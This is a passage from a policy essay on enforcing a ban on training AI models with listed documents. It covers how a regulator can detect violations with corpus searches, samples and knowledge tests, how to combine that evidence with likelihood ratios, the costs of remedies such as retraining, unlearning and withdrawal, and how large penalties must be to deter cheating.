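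The design could still miss a developer that added a few hundred listed papers to one short stretch of training, kept them out of the declared corpus and then removed or suppressed what the model learned. The corpus search would find nothing, and the knowledge test and a random rerun might both miss the cheating. To catch it, the regulator would depend mainly on insiders and on the institutions that hold the papers, which would know who had obtained copies.

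For a broad subject such as behavioural economics, the corpus search could find named articles but not the ideas in them, and the knowledge test would flag nearly every model. A regulator might then have to use something like China's approach, which checks a sample of the data and permits a certain rate of banned content.

### Adding up the evidence

Likelihood ratios let a regulator combine several results into one estimate. In this invented example, one developer in ten violates the ban, and the regulator has three clean results for one company.

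- **Clean records.** Nine in ten violators would produce a clean compliance file, and so would every honest developer. The ratio is 0.9.
- **A clean random sample.** The violator's listed items make up one in a million. A sample of 4,000 would miss them with probability (1 − 0.000001)<sup>4,000</sup>, or 0.996, and would always be clean for an honest developer. The ratio is 0.996.
- **A negative knowledge test.** The test detects 70 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest developers. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32.

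The odds before the checks are 1 to 9. Afterwards they are

(1/9) × 0.9 × 0.996 × 0.316 ≈ 0.031

| After this result | Estimated chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| No checks yet | 10% |
| Clean records | 9.1% |
| Clean sample | 9.1% |
| Negative knowledge test | 3.0% |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from the knowledge test. The sample takes 400 hours to read but changes the estimate by less than 0.05 percentage points. If the regulator replaced the sample with a corpus search that found the listed text in the data of 80 per cent of violators and produced no false positives, that ratio would be 0.2 and the final estimate would fall to 0.6 per cent.

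A positive knowledge test would have a ratio of 0.70 / 0.05, or 14. With clean records and a clean sample, the estimated chance of a violation would then be 58 per cent. That would easily justify searching the corpus again, but a regulator that imposed fines on this evidence would punish an innocent company about two times in five.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the checks are independent. Among violators, those with clean records must be as likely as the rest to fail the knowledge test, and the same must hold among honest developers. Real violators probably break this assumption, because a company careful enough to forge its records may also train its model not to reveal the banned content. If the test detects only 20 per cent of such companies, its ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.84, and the estimate after three clean results is 7.7 per cent instead of 3.0. The regulator can get a better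 figure by having a trusted laboratory deliberately build models that violate the ban, with some of its staff trying to conceal this, and counting how many pass every check.

The result also depends on the assumed share of developers that violate the ban. If that share were half, the same three clean results would leave a 22 per cent chance that a developer had violated it. Random inspections would show the regulator what share is realistic.

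### Remedies

A fine is the easiest penalty to impose, but it leaves the model and its knowledge in place. The law should punish deception more heavily than mistakes. A developer that ran an approved filter, reported its errors and missed some listed documents should pay little or nothing if it corrects the problem. Otherwise developers would have a reason not to look for their mistakes. Hiding a dataset or falsifying a compliance file should carry the heaviest penalty, even if the dataset is small.

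Retraining without the listed data is the most complete remedy. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, this would cost about $30 million in chip rental (10,000 chips for 41 days at $3 an hour each), plus staff, post-training and lost sales. A developer whose records show that the listed data first entered nine-tenths of the way through pretraining can go back to the last clean checkpoint and repeat only the final tenth, for about $3 million. A company that can't show when the data entered would have to repeat everything, which gives honest developers another reason to keep good checkpoints.

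Removing the knowledge after training, often called unlearning, costs much less than retraining but is less dependable. In *Deep Ignorance*, harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one such method. A regulator could accept unlearning as a temporary measure while the company retrains a model that stays on its own servers, but the regulator should first give the model the same harmless fine-tuning and test it again. Unlearning shouldn't count as a remedy for an open-weight model, because users could undo it.

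Withdrawal works quickly for a hosted service. Ablove and colleagues mention two Chinese AI services that authorities reportedly ordered to shut down in 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements. Withdrawing an open-weight model does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, so a regulator needs to finish checking such models before release. A withdrawal order should also cover any models the developer fine-tuned or distilled from the offending one. Otherwise the developer could sell the same knowledge under another name.

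American regulators have gone further and ordered companies to destroy models built with unlawful data, as well as the data itself. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models and algorithms developed with users' photos. In a 2022 settlement with the FTC, the diet company WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that an app had collected from children without proper parental consent. But these cases rested on consumer protection and children's privacy law, and neither company had to give up a general-purpose model that had cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A court might hesitate to order a company to destroy such a model over a few listed documents unless a statute clearly allowed it.

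Deletion can also destroy evidence. Before a developer deletes a model, the regulator should take an encrypted copy of the parameters and checkpoints, in case the company appeals or inspectors later need to find out which other models learned from it.

### How large a penalty has to be

A developer that cares only about money will obey if the expected penalty exceeds what it saves by cheating. If G is the saving, p the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a violation, and F the penalty, this requires

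F > G / p

Suppose cheating saves €30 million.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | €60 million |
| 20% | €150 million |
| 5% | €600 million |
| 1% | €3 billion |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum EU fine of €600 million, which is just enough if the chance of punishment is 5 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the necessary penalty would be 15 per cent of turnover, five times the legal maximum.

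Punishing innocent developers weakens deterrence, because a company that may be fined even if it complies gains less by complying. If q is the chance of wrongly punishing a compliant developer, the penalty has to exceed G / (p − q). With p at 5 per cent and q at 1 per cent, the minimum penalty rises from €600 million to €750 million. If p and q were equal, no fine would deter anyone. This is a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to confirm a positive knowledge test by checking the corpus before imposing a fine.

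Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the fine. Suppose the regulator inspects one developer in five each year, and a full inspection has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, so the chance of detection in any one year is 10 per cent. If developers have to keep their data and checkpoints for ten years, and each inspection is an independent attempt, the chance over the whole period is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65 per cent. The necessary penalty falls from €300 million to about €46 million. In practice the penalty would need to be higher, because managers may care less about a fine that arrives after they have left, and repeated inspections may miss the same thing each time. Even so, a long retention period requires only some storage, and it lets the regulator use search tools that did not exist when the developer trained the model.

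Large fines have little effect on companies that can't pay them. A start-up with €10 million in the bank loses no more from a €600 million fine than from a €10 million one, and its founders can close it and start another. For small developers, the regulator has to rely more on checks before release, orders to withdraw the model, and personal penalties for the officer who signed a false compliance file.
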